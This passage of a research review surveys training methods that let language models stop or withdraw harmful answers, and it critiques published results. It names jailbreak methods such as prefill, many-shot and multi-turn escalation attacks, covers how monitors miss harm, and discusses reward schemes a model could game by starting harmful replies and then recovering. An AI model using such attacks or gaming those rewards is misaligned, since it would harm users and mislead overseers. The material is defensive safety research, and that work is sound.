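The DPO stage produced most of the improvement. After SFT alone, Llama-3-8B reset on 0.2% of 1,033 harmful prompts, and safety barely improved. After DPO it reset on 49.9%. It's a bit surprising that SFT did so little, since it worked so well for Qi and colleagues. This may be because they started from a chat model that already refused reliably, while Zhang, Chi and colleagues started from base models and had to teach them a new token.

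The table shows the percentage of harmful replies after DPO on the same data, without and with resets. The adaptive attack searches for wording that draws out a harmful answer while keeping the reset token unlikely.

| Attack | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8 → 6.1 | 5.2 → 1.5 |
| Prefill | 50.4 → 11.6 | 85.0 → 2.6 |
| GCG | 77.0 → 32.0 | 62.5 → 16.5 |
| AutoDAN | 82.0 → 60.0 | 84.0 → 37.0 |
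| Adaptive | 82.0 → 27.5 | 73.0 → 21.0 |

As with Qi and colleagues' method, the gains are largest against prefill attacks and smaller against attacks that rework the request. On the harmful prompts, resets made users of the Llama model wait an extra second on average for the first text that wasn't discarded. The models almost never reset on ordinary requests. The protection works only if the provider controls what the user sees, since anyone running the model on their own computer can read the discarded text.

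Starting over is wasteful if a long, useful answer contains one offensive sentence. *BSAFE* (Sel, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains the model to replace only the bad passage. The model writes a marker, copies the passage word for word, writes a second marker and then writes a replacement. On prefilled HEx-PHI requests, four models trained this way produced unsafe continuations 5% to 6.3% of the time, compared with 61% to 77% for ordinary instruction-tuned versions. Sel, Li and colleagues emphasise that they don't train the model to generate the harmful parts. That is true of the original passage, but the training target includes the copy, so the model does learn to reproduce harmful text once it has written the first marker.

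*Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026) removes the copy. The model names the type of violation and the number of tokens to delete, and the software deletes them. The paper also builds its training data differently, by inserting harmful passages into good answers written by the model being trained. A judge preferred a model trained on BSAFE-style data to an ordinary one in only 28.2% of comparisons. The new data raised this to 49.4%. The printed training formula leaves the harmful passage out of the model's input, presumably by mistake, since this would teach the model to delete text that isn't there.

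After supervised fine-tuning on 300,000 recovery examples that begin with harmful text, the model is trained with reinforcement learning, with a second model judging its replies. Across five models, the attack success rate for harmful requests from a public chat dataset fell from 24–28% to 1–2%. When the attacker inserted harmful text partway through a reply, the rate fell from 68–81% to 3–7%.

The paper's GCG and decoding results call for more caution. Their four baseline figures exactly match the ones Qi and colleagues reported for Llama-2-7B-Chat, although the paper's main experiments use Gemma 2 and Llama 3. The table doesn't name a model, so it may compare results from different models.

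For the phone conversation, a full reset seems more suitable than a local repair, because an answer to turn four that explains secret tracking would have nothing useful left once that explanation was removed.

### Reinserting the start of the assistant's turn

Chat software marks the beginning of each assistant reply with a few special tokens, called the assistant header. In ordinary safety training, refusals come straight after this header. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) exploit this by inserting the header again while the model is still writing. The model then often refuses, as it would have at the start. Their method doesn't change the model's weights, so it works around shallow alignment instead of fixing it.

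In the version called *rethinking*, the software pauses at regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, and copies the reply so far. It adds the header to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the original reply stops and the user gets the refusal. Otherwise, the software discards the copy and the original reply continues.

The other version generates no extra text. It uses a linear probe, a simple classifier, to classify the reply as harmful or not from the model's internal activations at the inserted header. The researchers trained the probe on conversations from two public collections. Its accuracy on held-out conversations was above 99.5% across model families, and consistently higher than that of a probe using activations at the last token the model had written.

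Zhang, Estornell and colleagues also used much longer prefills to test a version of Gemma-2-9B trained on recovery examples with Qi and colleagues' method. After 500 harmful tokens, it refused 47% to 61% of requests, depending on the request set. The unmodified model refused at most 1.3%, and the probe stopped nearly 100%. Recovery training helped at this depth, but far less than Qi and colleagues' tests with 40 tokens suggest. Their method never places a refusal after more than 100 harmful tokens, so the model may have learned partly *where* refusals occur. The obvious next step is to draw $k$ from a wider range.

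In the same comparison, recovery training did not appear to increase over-refusal, which AlpacaEval doesn't measure directly. On XSTest, the recovery-trained Gemma refused 12.8% of harmless prompts, slightly fewer than the unmodified model's 14.0%.

Rethinking depends on how well the model already refuses. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate above 95% even after 500 prefilled tokens, compared with below 25% after only 100 without it. It did worse on a DeepSeek model with weaker safety training, although the probe still worked well there. In either version, up to 100 harmful tokens can reach the user between checks unless the software holds them back.

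### Deeper suppression without recovery examples

In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) also report safety training whose effect extends further into a reply, but they don't use recovery examples. They train on ordinary DPO pairs, in which the preferred reply is safe and the rejected one is unsafe, and change the order of the pairs.

About 7,400 training pairs are sorted by difficulty and divided into three stages. A pair counts as easy if the untrained model's own answer resembles the safe reply more than the other reply. Within each stage, training starts with the easiest pairs and gradually adds harder ones. Between stages, the current model becomes the new reference model for DPO.

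Replacing the reference model probably matters a lot, because it resets both ratios in the DPO loss to 1. The updates, which had been shrinking, return to their full initial size, so the model can move further from where it began.

To measure depth, Kumar and colleagues take unsafe replies and calculate, at each position $t$,

$$\delta(t) = \log \frac{p_{\text{before}}(t)}{p_{\text{after}}(t)},$$

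where $p_{\text{before}}(t)$ and $p_{\text{after}}(t)$ are the probabilities of the unsafe token at that position before and after safety training. The result is positive when training has made the token less likely. Between positions 20 and 100, the average was 3.3 for standard DPO and 9.0 for the staged version. A typical token in an unsafe reply was therefore about 27 times less likely than before training in the first case and about 8,000 times less likely in the second.

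It makes sense that DPO can do this without recovery examples, because its loss lowers the probability of the whole rejected reply and can therefore lower the probability of tokens anywhere in it. But making one harmful wording unlikely doesn't guarantee a refusal, because the model can give the same help in other words. The prefill results support this. Each cell gives the attack success rate (ASR), in per cent, with 20 harmful tokens prefilled.

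| Model | Before safety training | Standard DPO | Staged training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 88.2 | 41.6 | 29.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.8 | 60.0 | 23.5 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 82.0 | 34.2 | 15.3 |

Staged training clearly improves on standard DPO, but all three rates remain well above the 3.4% that Qi and colleagues reported for a prefill of the same length. This comparison is only suggestive because the models, judges and requests differ. Kumar and colleagues also started from models whose safety training had been deliberately removed, which is harder than starting from a chat model that already refuses.

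Scores on a broad knowledge test fell modestly, by 0.9 to 3 points relative to standard DPO, and over-refusal on XSTest stayed close to zero. The method changes only the order of the pairs and the reference model, so a trainer could presumably combine it with recovery examples.

### Does learning to recover make a harmful start cheaper?

If training rewards a model for recovering from a harmful opening but doesn't penalize the opening, the model might start harmful answers more often, because it can still earn the reward by recovering. Some of those recoveries will fail.

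For the SFT version, the mask partly addresses this objection. It keeps a recovery example from directly making the harmful opening more likely, but the example doesn't directly make that opening less likely either. The examples with $k = 0$ do discourage a harmful opening, because they train the model to refuse from the first word. They make up half of Qi and colleagues' safety data, and without them the objection would be much harder to answer.

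If recovery training works well, harmful starts would have to become much more common to outweigh its benefit. Suppose a model starts a harmful answer to 2% of harmful requests and finishes 90% of those, giving complete harmful answers to 1.8% of requests. If recovery training cuts the share it finishes to 10%, the model would have to start harmful answers to more than 18% of requests before complete harmful answers became more common. This calculation counts only finished answers, but a harmful start may do damage even when the model recovers if the user can see the opening.

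The objection is stronger for reinforcement learning. Sel, Keshava and colleagues give a reply the following rewards:

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Writes a safe reply without backtracking | 1 |
| Writes harmful text and corrects it well | 1 |
| Writes harmful text and corrects it badly | −0.2 |
| Deletes text that was safe | −0.5 |
| Writes harmful text and doesn't backtrack | −1 |

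Sel, Keshava and colleagues argue that this reward scheme encourages the model to write safe content directly, but a perfect recovery receives the same reward as a clean reply. If 95% of recoveries succeed, a harmful start followed by backtracking receives 0.94 on average, only 0.06 less than a clean reply, whereas a harmful reply without backtracking receives 2 less. Lowering the reward for a successful recovery to, say, 0.8 would preserve a reason to start safely.

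The DPO pairs for resets have a similar gap, because neither kind of pair ranks an immediate refusal above a response that starts with harmful text, resets, and then gives the same refusal. C2-Syn's ranking includes that comparison.

The best available evidence comes from a test in which Sel, Keshava and colleagues prevented their trained model from producing any backtracking tokens. Its attack success rate rose from 1% to 18%, compared with 24% for the original model and 22% for one trained by reinforcement learning without backtracking. Most of the safety gain therefore depends on the ability to backtrack, but even without it the model was no worse than the other two. If training had taught the model to start harmful answers freely, its rate without backtracking would probably have been higher than 22%.

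Zhang, Chi and colleagues ran a milder version of this test by making the reset token much less likely. At the strongest setting, the Llama model's rate of harmful replies roughly doubled to about 3%, still below the 5.2% for the model trained without resets.

Neither experiment directly counts harmful starts, and the reset rate can't replace that count. The Llama model reset on about half of the harmful prompts, although its counterpart without resets gave a harmful reply to only one in twenty. Zhang, Chi and colleagues attribute the high rate partly to resets after text that was still safe. Some resets might also follow harmful openings that the counterpart wouldn't have written. Scoring the discarded text for harm, and comparing it with openings of the same length from the counterpart, would distinguish these two explanations.

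## Recovering in a later turn after partial compliance

A model that stops partway through a reply can still keep most of a harmful answer from the user. But in the phone conversation, the assistant began to explain secret tracking at turn four, and by turn five the user has read that message and asked for more. The assistant can now only decline to add more and perhaps retract some of what it said.

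Recovering in a later turn should be easier in one respect than stopping mid-reply, because turn five opens with a fresh assistant header, which Zhang, Estornell and colleagues found often prompts a refusal by itself. But the history now contains an answer that helps with stalking, and the model may treat it as a precedent. The user can also cite that precedent by pointing out that the assistant has already explained half the method.

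### Writing the recovery

The training example keeps the partial answer in the history but excludes it from the loss. The target is the assistant's reply to the fifth message, which might read: "I shouldn't have started explaining how to secretly follow your former partner. Following them could frighten or endanger them, so I won't continue. If you still share a phone contract, I can help you separate it openly, and I can help you find someone to talk to about the break-up."

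This reply admits the earlier mistake without repeating any of the method or saying whether it would have worked, because either would give the user more help.

Suppose the partial answer is 200 tokens long and the recovery is 70. If the trainer forgets to mask the partial answer, about three quarters of the trained tokens would be harmful help. The model would learn to give harmful help before apologising, and a user who left after turn four would have received the help without the apology.

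A stock refusal such as "I can't help with tracking someone" would be fine at turn four, but at turn five it doesn't withdraw the earlier answer or explain why the assistant has changed course, so the user can cite that answer again in the next message. Existing instructions for writing refusals tend to produce replies like this. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) has a model rewrite a harmful reply as a refusal that briefly explains the risk and, where appropriate, redirects the user. The instructions forbid partial compliance in the new reply but don't require it to address help given earlier. Rahman and colleagues ask for a refusal that is consistent with the conversation history, which is awkward if that history contains help the assistant should withdraw.

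Training chatbots to take back something they said predates most of this work. *SaFeRDialogues* (2021) collected dialogues in which one speaker says something unsafe, the other objects, and the first responds gracefully. In one example, a speaker asks about ways to evade taxes and the other replies that tax evasion is illegal. A chatbot trained on the dialogues apologised for not realising this, while the original chatbot insisted that it wasn't illegal if you didn't get caught. A version with a safety filter changed the subject to upholstery. In the phone conversation, though, the user wants more of the partial answer instead of objecting to it, so the model has to notice the mistake by itself.

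One argument for the stock refusal is that a model trained to apologise for earlier answers may apologise for good ones, and the frightened user could then stop trusting correct advice about her phone. The training data would therefore need to include conversations in which the earlier answer was detailed and sensitive but appropriate, and the right reply is to carry on.

### How strong is the precedent?

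*Many-shot jailbreaking* is an extreme use of precedent. The attacker fills the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant behaves badly, then adds a new request. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to resist it. Each cell gives the percentage of replies, before and after training, that one judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found appropriate. In the last column, the invented assistant insults the user.

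| Invented exchanges in the history | Answers to harmful questions | Insults |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 → 98 | 98 → 98 |
| 4 | 96 → 98 | 58 → 98 |
| 48 | 56 → 98 | 4 → 100 |

Before training, four bad answers had no visible effect on harmful questions but made the model misbehave 42% of the time in the insult test, so the strength of a precedent depends a lot on the behaviour. The phone conversation contains only one partial answer, but it could easily matter more than several of the invented exchanges, because it is about what the user asks for next and they are unrelated to the final request.

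The training data had about 4,000 examples, including ordinary conversations. In the attack examples, the bad answers stay in the history and the loss covers only a final reply that breaks the pattern. These turn-level recovery examples worked very well. The shortest attack in training had eight exchanges, so the improvement on four-exchange attacks shows some generalisation to shorter histories. The trained model also refused less often on a set of harmless prompts that look harmful. In long, ordinary conversations, however, the same judge preferred the original model's replies 53% of the time and the trained model's 22%.

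Since the earlier answers concern other questions, the model has nothing to withdraw in its final reply. The study therefore shows that a model can learn to ignore bad precedents, but not whether acknowledging them would work better.

Ackerman and Panickssery also tried leaving some of the bad answers unmasked. This was very effective against the attack, and the model's own replies still looked fine in their tests, but they abandoned it because the model might have been learning the bad behaviour. Their result is also a poor guide to the phone example. The unmasked answers were in the user's message, so the model was partly learning to predict what an attacker writes. An unmasked partial answer at turn four would be in the assistant's own message, so the model would be learning to write it as the assistant.

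In a post on protecting users' well-being, Anthropic describes a more realistic test, in which newer models continue real conversations about suicide, self-harm or other mental health struggles, some of which older Claude models had handled badly. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 73% and the older Opus 4.1 36%. Anthropic considers this test harder than an ordinary conversation because a model reads the earlier replies as its own and tries to stay consistent with them.

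That explanation is plausible, but the figures don't establish it. In a separate test with synthetic multi-turn conversations, the same three models scored 86%, 78% and 56%. Opus 4.5 did better with the inherited history, and the other two did worse. The two tests used different conversations, so neither result isolates the effect of the earlier answers.

The same technique gave much lower scores for *sycophancy*, telling people what they want to hear. Opus 4.5 corrected course in 10% of conversations, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Anthropic hadn't selected these conversations for bad replies, so some may have needed little correction. The company attributes much of the difference to how strongly it trained each model to push back. These results suggest that a model can recover well from one kind of mistake and poorly from another, so a high score on self-harm conversations is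 weak evidence of how it would do in the phone conversation.

### Does training on single replies carry over?

In most recovery data, including C2-Syn, each example has one request and one reply. A model that learns from this data to treat harmful text as a reason to stop could also apply that lesson to harmful text in an earlier message. But it might learn only to interrupt itself mid-sentence, which wouldn't help in a later turn, when the harmful reply is already complete.

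Zhao and colleagues tested this kind of transfer with a method called DOOR, which has two parts. One trains a refusal after the opening of a harmful reply, as Qi and colleagues do. The other is a form of *unlearning*, which makes the whole harmful reply less likely:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DOOR}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{<k}) - \frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\big(-\beta\log\rho(h)\big)\Big]$$

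Here $x$ is the request, $r$ the refusal, $h$ the harmful reply, $h_{<k}$ its opening and $\rho$ the ratio from the DPO loss. Unlike the training of the refusal, the push against the harmful reply weakens as that reply becomes less likely. With $\beta = 0.5$, it falls to about a fifth of its initial strength once the reply is 100 times less likely than at the start.

A variant, W-DOOR, gives more weight to the tokens that matter most in a refusal, such as "cannot". Both versions train only on single-turn data, made up of 400 harmful requests, each with a safe and a harmful reply, and 400 ordinary examples.

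For the multi-turn test, Zhao and colleagues used the Crescendo attack to turn harmful requests into dialogues of two to ten turns. The original model wrote the earlier replies, and every trained version received the same stored history. They scored only the last reply. The table gives attack success rates (ASR) as percentages. "Recovery SFT" is Qi and colleagues' method, and representation rerouting trains a model's internal representations to block harmful output.

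| Training | Llama-3-8B, prefill | Llama-3-8B, multi-turn | Gemma-2-2B, prefill | Gemma-2-2B, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7 | 52.1 | 34.6 | 55.4 |
| Recovery SFT | 7.1 | 51.1 | 1.0 | 50.5 |
| DPO | 21.0 | 52.1 | 6.0 | 44.6 |
| DOOR | 5.5 | 48.9 | 0.9 | 52.5 |
| W-DOOR | 3.4 | 44.7 | 0.5 | 34.7 |
| Representation rerouting | 33.8 | 21.3 | – | – |

Recovery SFT stopped nearly all prefill attacks but had almost no effect on multi-turn attacks, whose success rate on Llama fell from 52.1% to 51.1%. That drop is a single dialogue, since Zhao and colleagues list 94 dialogues for Llama and the rates fit that number exactly. Adding unlearning stopped two more attacks on Llama but made Gemma slightly more vulnerable. W-DOOR helped more, especially on Gemma.

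Zhao and colleagues conclude that resistance to prefill attacks is a reliable measure of overall robustness. That doesn't fit representation rerouting, which was the weakest trained method in the table against prefills and by far the strongest against multi-turn attacks. Their explanation for the poor multi-turn results is more convincing: the refusal training contained no multi-turn or long-context data. Training examples could be at most 512 tokens long, and a few turns of conversation can exceed that.

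W-DOOR reportedly gives more protection as conversations get longer, while the other methods tend to get worse. This would be interesting if it held up, but only four of the Llama dialogues have eight or more turns.

The test is noisy in another way. Zhao and colleagues kept only dialogues in which the attack had worked on the original model, but only about half of them counted as successes against that same model in the final evaluation. The judge may have been stricter the second time, or the model may have answered differently, but in either case a difference of a few points between methods means little.

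The paper measures what the recovery component contributes by comparing results with and without the harmful openings, but only for prefill attacks, where the openings clearly help. In the multi-turn result for recovery SFT, the effect of the openings can't be separated from that of ordinary refusal training, although the combined benefit is small.

A later paper, *TRACE* (Li, Li and colleagues, October 2026), reaches a similar result for DOOR with attacks that adapt to the model's replies. Its method shares only its name with Miah and colleagues' work. Li, Li and colleagues also train on 400 single-turn requests, each with a safe and a harmful reply, and use no recovery examples. The method identifies which tokens of the safe reply matter most and makes selected parts of the harmful reply less likely.

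To weight the safe reply, it compares the original model with a copy whose tendency to refuse has been removed. Let $r_j$ be the log of how many times as likely token $j$ is under the original model as under the copy. The weight depends on

$$G_j = r_j + \lambda G_{j+1},$$

so an early token gets some credit for what follows. Suppose $r$ is 0.2 for "I", 2 for "cannot" and 0.5 for "help", with $\lambda = 0.5$. Then $G$ is about 1.3, 2.3 and 0.5. The word "I" now counts for more than "help", because it leads into "cannot".

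In the harmful reply, the method picks the positions where training has most raised the harmful token's probability relative to the original model. At those positions, it lowers the probability of that token and of the most likely alternatives, so the model can't just switch to a synonym. A separate penalty limits how much training changes the model overall.

The table gives the mean ASR, in per cent, over seven multi-turn attacks, five of which adapt to the model under test.

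| Model | Original | DOOR | W-DOOR | Contrastive-erasure TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 62.3 | 59.7 | 53.1 | 26.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.9 | 61.3 | 59.3 | 27.1 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 56.4 | 54.1 | 49.9 | 27.3 |

Single-turn training can carry over to conversations, but DOOR's combination of recovery and unlearning mostly doesn't. On Llama, removing the token weights raised the new method's mean attack success rate (ASR) from 27.1% to 50.4%, while removing the erasure raised it to 34.9%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from teaching the refusal differently. The trained Llama refused 17.2% of safe XSTest prompts, compared with 5.5% before training. A gentler setting lowered this to 12.2% but raised the mean ASR to 31.3%.

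Some of the comparison figures look unreliable. The seven multi-turn rates for the original Qwen-3.5-27B match those for Llama-3.1-8B to two decimal places, and three baselines have the same score on one attack for both Gemma and Qwen-3.5-9B. These are probably copying errors. The new method's results don't repeat this way, but the repeated figures make the size of its advantage less certain.

Even without those errors, the experiment couldn't measure recovery, because it counts an attack as successful if *any* turn produces a harmful answer. A model that gives a harmful answer at turn four and withdraws its help at turn five gets the same score as one that complies fully.

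Li and colleagues also derive a condition under which training on single requests should transfer. Their bound on the expected number of unsafe turns is

$$R \le \big[1-\rho\,(1-e^{2\varepsilon-\Delta})\big]B + L.$$

$B$ is the risk the original model would pose in the contexts the trained model encounters. $\rho$ (unrelated to DPO's ratio) is the share of that risk with a counterpart in the training data, and $\Delta$ measures how strongly training suppressed the unsafe tokens there. $L$ is any risk that training added elsewhere. The important quantity here is $\varepsilon$, the most that the chance of an unsafe token can differ between a conversation and a single request with the same intent.

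Suppose $\rho = 0.8$, $\Delta = 3$ and $L = 0$. If $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the bound is about 31% of $B$. If the partial answer at turn four sets a precedent strong enough to raise $\varepsilon$ to 1.5, the bound is all of $B$, and the theory no longer guarantees any reduction. Training might still help, but the calculation shows why success on single requests may not carry over to a conversation in which the assistant has already helped.

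### Raising the alarm after the answer has gone out

Software around the model can also respond to earlier partial compliance, without any training. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, have a language model rate each user message for risk from 1 to 5. Further checks look for escalation in the history and, after a reply has gone out, ask whether it might facilitate harm. That last verdict affects the *next* turn:

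$$F_i = R_i + \Big(1-\frac{R_i-1}{4}\Big)\sqrt{\alpha J_h^2+\beta J_r^2}$$

$R_i$ is the risk of the current message. $J_h$ and $J_r$ are the previous turn's verdicts on the history and the reply. Each is 0 if the check found nothing and a fixed positive number otherwise. The model answers normally if $F_i$ is at most 2, answers under safety constraints if $F_i$ is above 2 but at most 3.5, and refuses if it is higher. A run of scores that never falls adds a penalty.

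Suppose the user's fifth message asks what comes next and gets a rating of 2. If neither check found anything, the score stays at 2 and the model answers normally. If the reply check flagged the partial answer at turn four, then with illustrative values of $J_r = 2$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the score rises to about 3.1 and the model answers under constraints. The earlier help then makes further help less likely instead of serving as a precedent for it.

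Against X-Teaming on Llama-3-8B, the full system reduced the attack success rate from 86.7% to 1.6%, compared with 17.1% without the reply check. This is the best evidence available that reacting to the assistant's own earlier answers helps, although it concerns an external check and not a model that has learned to recover. The check also lets the first bad answer through by design. Ma and colleagues argue that a single partly helpful reply rarely completes an attack, but if turn four already contained a working tracking method, a stricter reply in turn five would achieve very little.

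After one refusal, the system refuses every later message without evaluating it. Removing this rule raised the attack success rate to only 5.1%, so most of the protection doesn't depend on it. With the rule in place, a recovery reply can't usefully offer other help, because the assistant would refuse if the user accepted. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may be too conservative for general use. The checks also add about 15 to 22 seconds per turn on the hardware they used, which is a long delay for a chat assistant.

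### The missing experiment

No published test appears to hold an escalating conversation fixed, change only whether the assistant has already given partial help, and score the next reply. DOOR's stored dialogues come close, but nobody has labelled which ones contain partial compliance before the last turn, and there is no matching set of dialogues without it.

A test of how partial compliance affects later replies would need two versions of each conversation, one in which the assistant gives partial help at turn four and one in which it refuses. The user's fifth message has to make sense after both, so it should state what the user wants instead of just asking for more. The difference in the rate of harmful replies at turn five would then directly measure the effect of the partial help.

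*Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* (2026) gives a usable rule for finding partial help. An earlier turn counts as support if the final harmful answer reuses its information, combines it with other information or puts it into practice. Applying the rule requires knowing how the conversation ended, which is acceptable for choosing test cases because the model never has to predict the label.

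The training comparison would start from one model and give it the same number of examples from each of these sets:

| Training set | Harmful text in the context | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Late refusal | None | Refusal at turn four |
| Single-reply recovery | Opening of the current reply | Refusal partway through |
| Turn-level stock refusal | Finished reply at turn four | Refusal that ignores the earlier help |
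| Turn-level withdrawal | Finished reply at turn four | Refusal that withdraws the earlier help |

If single-reply recovery beats late refusal at turn five, then what a model learns from recovering within one reply carries over to conversations. The last two rows test whether acknowledging the mistake matters. The partial answers should come from the model being trained as well as from other models, since a model may more readily reject text in an unfamiliar style.

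The judge has to score the new reply without penalizing it for what is already in the conversation. Zhu and colleagues instruct the judge to treat a reply as harmless if it identifies and corrects dangerous advice from earlier turns. A separate score should record whether the model wrongly withdraws good advice in the frightened user's conversation. The test would also benefit from a sixth message in which the user points out that the assistant helped before, because a withdrawal seems most likely to do better than a stock refusal there.

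The test would need roughly 700 independent conversations per training set to distinguish an ASR of 10% from one of 15%, compared with the 94 in DOOR's Llama test. The estimate of 700 assumes the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

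## Does earlier intervention prevent more harm?

People who favour stepping in early make two claims about the answers that come before a harmful request. Those answers may already give the user part of what they need, and they may make the model less likely to refuse the request when it comes. If refusals do weaken in this way, a model trained on latent-risk turns as well as harmful ones should give fewer harmful answers than a model trained on harmful turns alone. *Not All Turns Matter* comes closest to testing this, because the researchers trained the same model with and without the latent-risk turns. (They also call their method TRACE, but it has nothing to do with the two methods of that name described earlier.)

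### Finding the latent-risk turns

The researchers began with 4,464 conversations in which an attack had succeeded. They deleted one earlier exchange at a time, kept the final question unchanged and had the model answer again. If the new answer was harmless, they counted the deleted exchange as critical to the attack. In the phone conversation, they would delete turn three, in which the user mentions the former partner, and repeat the request for secret tracking. If the model then refused, they would count turn three as critical.

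A safety classifier then sorted the critical turns by the assistant's reply. Turns with harmless replies went into a latent-risk group, while those with already harmful replies joined the conversations' final turns in a direct-harm group. The dataset has 2,248 latent-risk turns and 4,777 direct-harm turns.

The deletion test found only 2,528 critical turns, so at least 1,936 of the conversations (43%) contained no earlier exchange whose removal would have prevented the harmful answer. This counts somewhat against the view that early turns usually decide the outcome. But some of these conversations may have had only one turn. The test also misses turns with overlapping effects, because if turns two and three are each enough to make the model comply, deleting just one of them won't prevent the harmful answer.

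A more basic limitation is that deleting an exchange removes it from the model's context but not from the user's memory. A stalker who learned at turn two how to check whether location sharing is on still knows this after the researchers delete that turn. The test therefore identifies the turns that made the model more likely to help, which may not be the ones that taught the user most.

### Two kinds of rewrite

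For each turn, a language model wrote a better reply, and DPO trained the target model to prefer it to the original. At direct-harm turns, the new reply was a refusal with a short explanation. At latent-risk turns, the language model was instructed to keep answering, leave out details that would make later misuse easier, and state legitimate uses for the information. It could refuse only if the current question required it.

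At turn three of the phone conversation, the new reply would be close to the CAUTION reply that Miah and colleagues reward, but it would also warn against using the setting to follow someone without their consent.

Unlike the writer of the refusals, the writer of the latent-risk replies saw the attacker's goal, so the hindsight objection to MUSE-D applies here too. The damage should be smaller, though, because an innocent user still gets most of an answer.

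### Three conversations out of 477

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B and tested it with three multi-turn attacks: ActorAttack, the MUSE search program's attack and one of their own. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent, including for two older training recipes.

| Training | ActorAttack | MUSE attack | Paper's own attack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.17 | 51.57 | 87.84 | 62.19 |
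| SafeMTData | 3.14 | 9.43 | 28.30 | 13.62 |
| MUSE-D | 30.81 | 6.28 | 50.94 | 29.34 |
| New recipe, direct-harm turns only | 17.61 | 1.26 | 10.06 | 9.64 |
| New recipe, with latent-risk turns | 15.72 | 1.89 | 9.43 | 9.01 |

(The paper prints 58.63 as the average for the untrained model, but its three figures average 62.19.)

Adding the latent-risk turns lowered the average attack success rate by 0.63 percentage points. The paper doesn't name the test set for this comparison, but the trained models' rates fit 159 prompts per attack and two of the untrained model's figures match its HarmBench results, so it may be the 159-prompt HarmBench set used elsewhere in the paper. If so, 43 of 477 attacks succeeded with the latent-risk turns and 46 without them. With those turns, ActorAttack had three fewer successes, the MUSE attack had one more and the paper's own attack had one fewer.

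This difference is far too small to interpret. If the 477 conversations are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 points worse to about 4 points better. The version without latent-risk turns also had about a third fewer training pairs, so even a reliable improvement of this size might have come from the extra data. The paper attributes the improvement to early intervention, but these results don't support that.

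These results also don't show that early intervention is useless. Training on direct-harm turns had already removed most of the successful attacks, so there was little left to improve. About 300 of those turns came before the end of a conversation, because the assistant's reply was already harmful. Both versions being compared therefore step in before the last turn when necessary, but only one also changes replies that look harmless.

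More importantly, the comparison tests only whether training on earlier turns makes a later harmful answer less likely. It doesn't measure the other claimed benefit of early intervention, that the user learns less along the way.

The paper also reports that the latent-risk turns helped general ability. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy was 0.356 with them, 0.320 without them, and 0.342 for the untrained model. If the researchers used the main set of 448 questions, the gap between the first two scores is about 16 questions, or a little over one standard error. The paper also says the recipe avoids over-refusal, but the comparison includes no over-refusal test, and science questions are a poor substitute for one.

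### Why the other recipes don't settle it

SafeMTData places a refusal at the first harmful reply, while MUSE-D combines late refusals with safer replies at risky intermediate turns. The table does not establish that refusing only late works better. SafeMTData's average ASR is less than half of MUSE-D's, but the new recipe has the lowest average of all, and it also changes intermediate replies.

The recipes differ in too many other ways to attribute these results to timing. SafeMTData uses SFT and the other two use DPO. The recipes also use different numbers of conversations, written by different programs. This test used the dataset from MUSE-D's public repository, so the shortage of refusals that seemed to hold MUSE-D back in *ShallowDefend*'s rerun may have affected it too.

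Each recipe's data also came from one of the three test attacks: SafeMTData from ActorAttack, MUSE-D from the MUSE attack and the new recipe from the paper's own attack. If you leave out each recipe's own attack, the average ASR is 18.9% for SafeMTData, 40.9% for MUSE-D and 8.8% for the new recipe. Without the latent-risk turns, the new recipe still averages 9.4%. These turns therefore explain little of its advantage over the other two, which may come from having more and harder examples of harmful turns.

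Results on single messages, where a model has no chance to step in earlier or later, also show how much depends on factors other than timing. The attack success rate of adversarially worded single messages rose from 36.4% to 41.8% after training on SafeMTData, while both versions of the new recipe lowered it to about 8%.

### Locating the harm-enabling turn

Shen and colleagues treat when to step in and how to train the assistant as different questions. Their system, TurnGate, is a separate monitor built on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. It reads the conversation and the assistant's pending reply, then passes or blocks that reply.

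The monitor's target is the harm-enabling turn, which they define as

$$t^* = \min\{\,t : \text{Suff}(x_t, g) = 1\,\}.$$

Here $x_t$ is the conversation up to turn $t$, including the pending reply, and $g$ is the harmful goal. $\text{Suff}$ is 1 if the information in $x_t$ is enough for a capable person to achieve $g$, and 0 otherwise. If the information never becomes sufficient, $t^*$ is infinite.

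Shen and colleagues built the dataset from 400 harmful and 400 benign starting prompts in chemistry and cybersecurity, generating up to 20 conversations from each. For harmful prompts, a simulated attacker adapted its questions to the assistant's answers. An automated judge that knew the attacker's goal checked whether each pending reply was sufficient to enable the harm. The conversation ended at the first reply that was, so the harm-enabling turn is always the last turn of a harmful conversation. The benign conversations came from a similar process with a legitimate goal. All conversations from one starting prompt went into the same part of the dataset, so the test prompts were new to the monitor.

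TurnGate was trained first on a PASS or BLOCK label for every turn, then with reinforcement learning. The reward penalises passing the harm-enabling reply, blocking a benign conversation and, to an adjustable degree, blocking a harmful conversation too soon. One scoring version gives a block at turn $\eta$ partial credit of $\eta/t^*$. In the phone conversation, where $t^* = 4$, blocking at turn three would earn 0.75 and blocking at turn one would earn 0.25.

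The table shows how several monitors did on the test conversations, in per cent. The last three are all trained versions of Qwen3-4B.

| Monitor | Benign conversations passed | Attacks blocked at $t^*$ | Attacks blocked earlier | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, user messages only | 64.8 | 29.2 | 29.6 | 41.2 |
| GPT-5.2, full conversation and pending reply | 82.6 | 13.9 | 7.3 | 78.7 |
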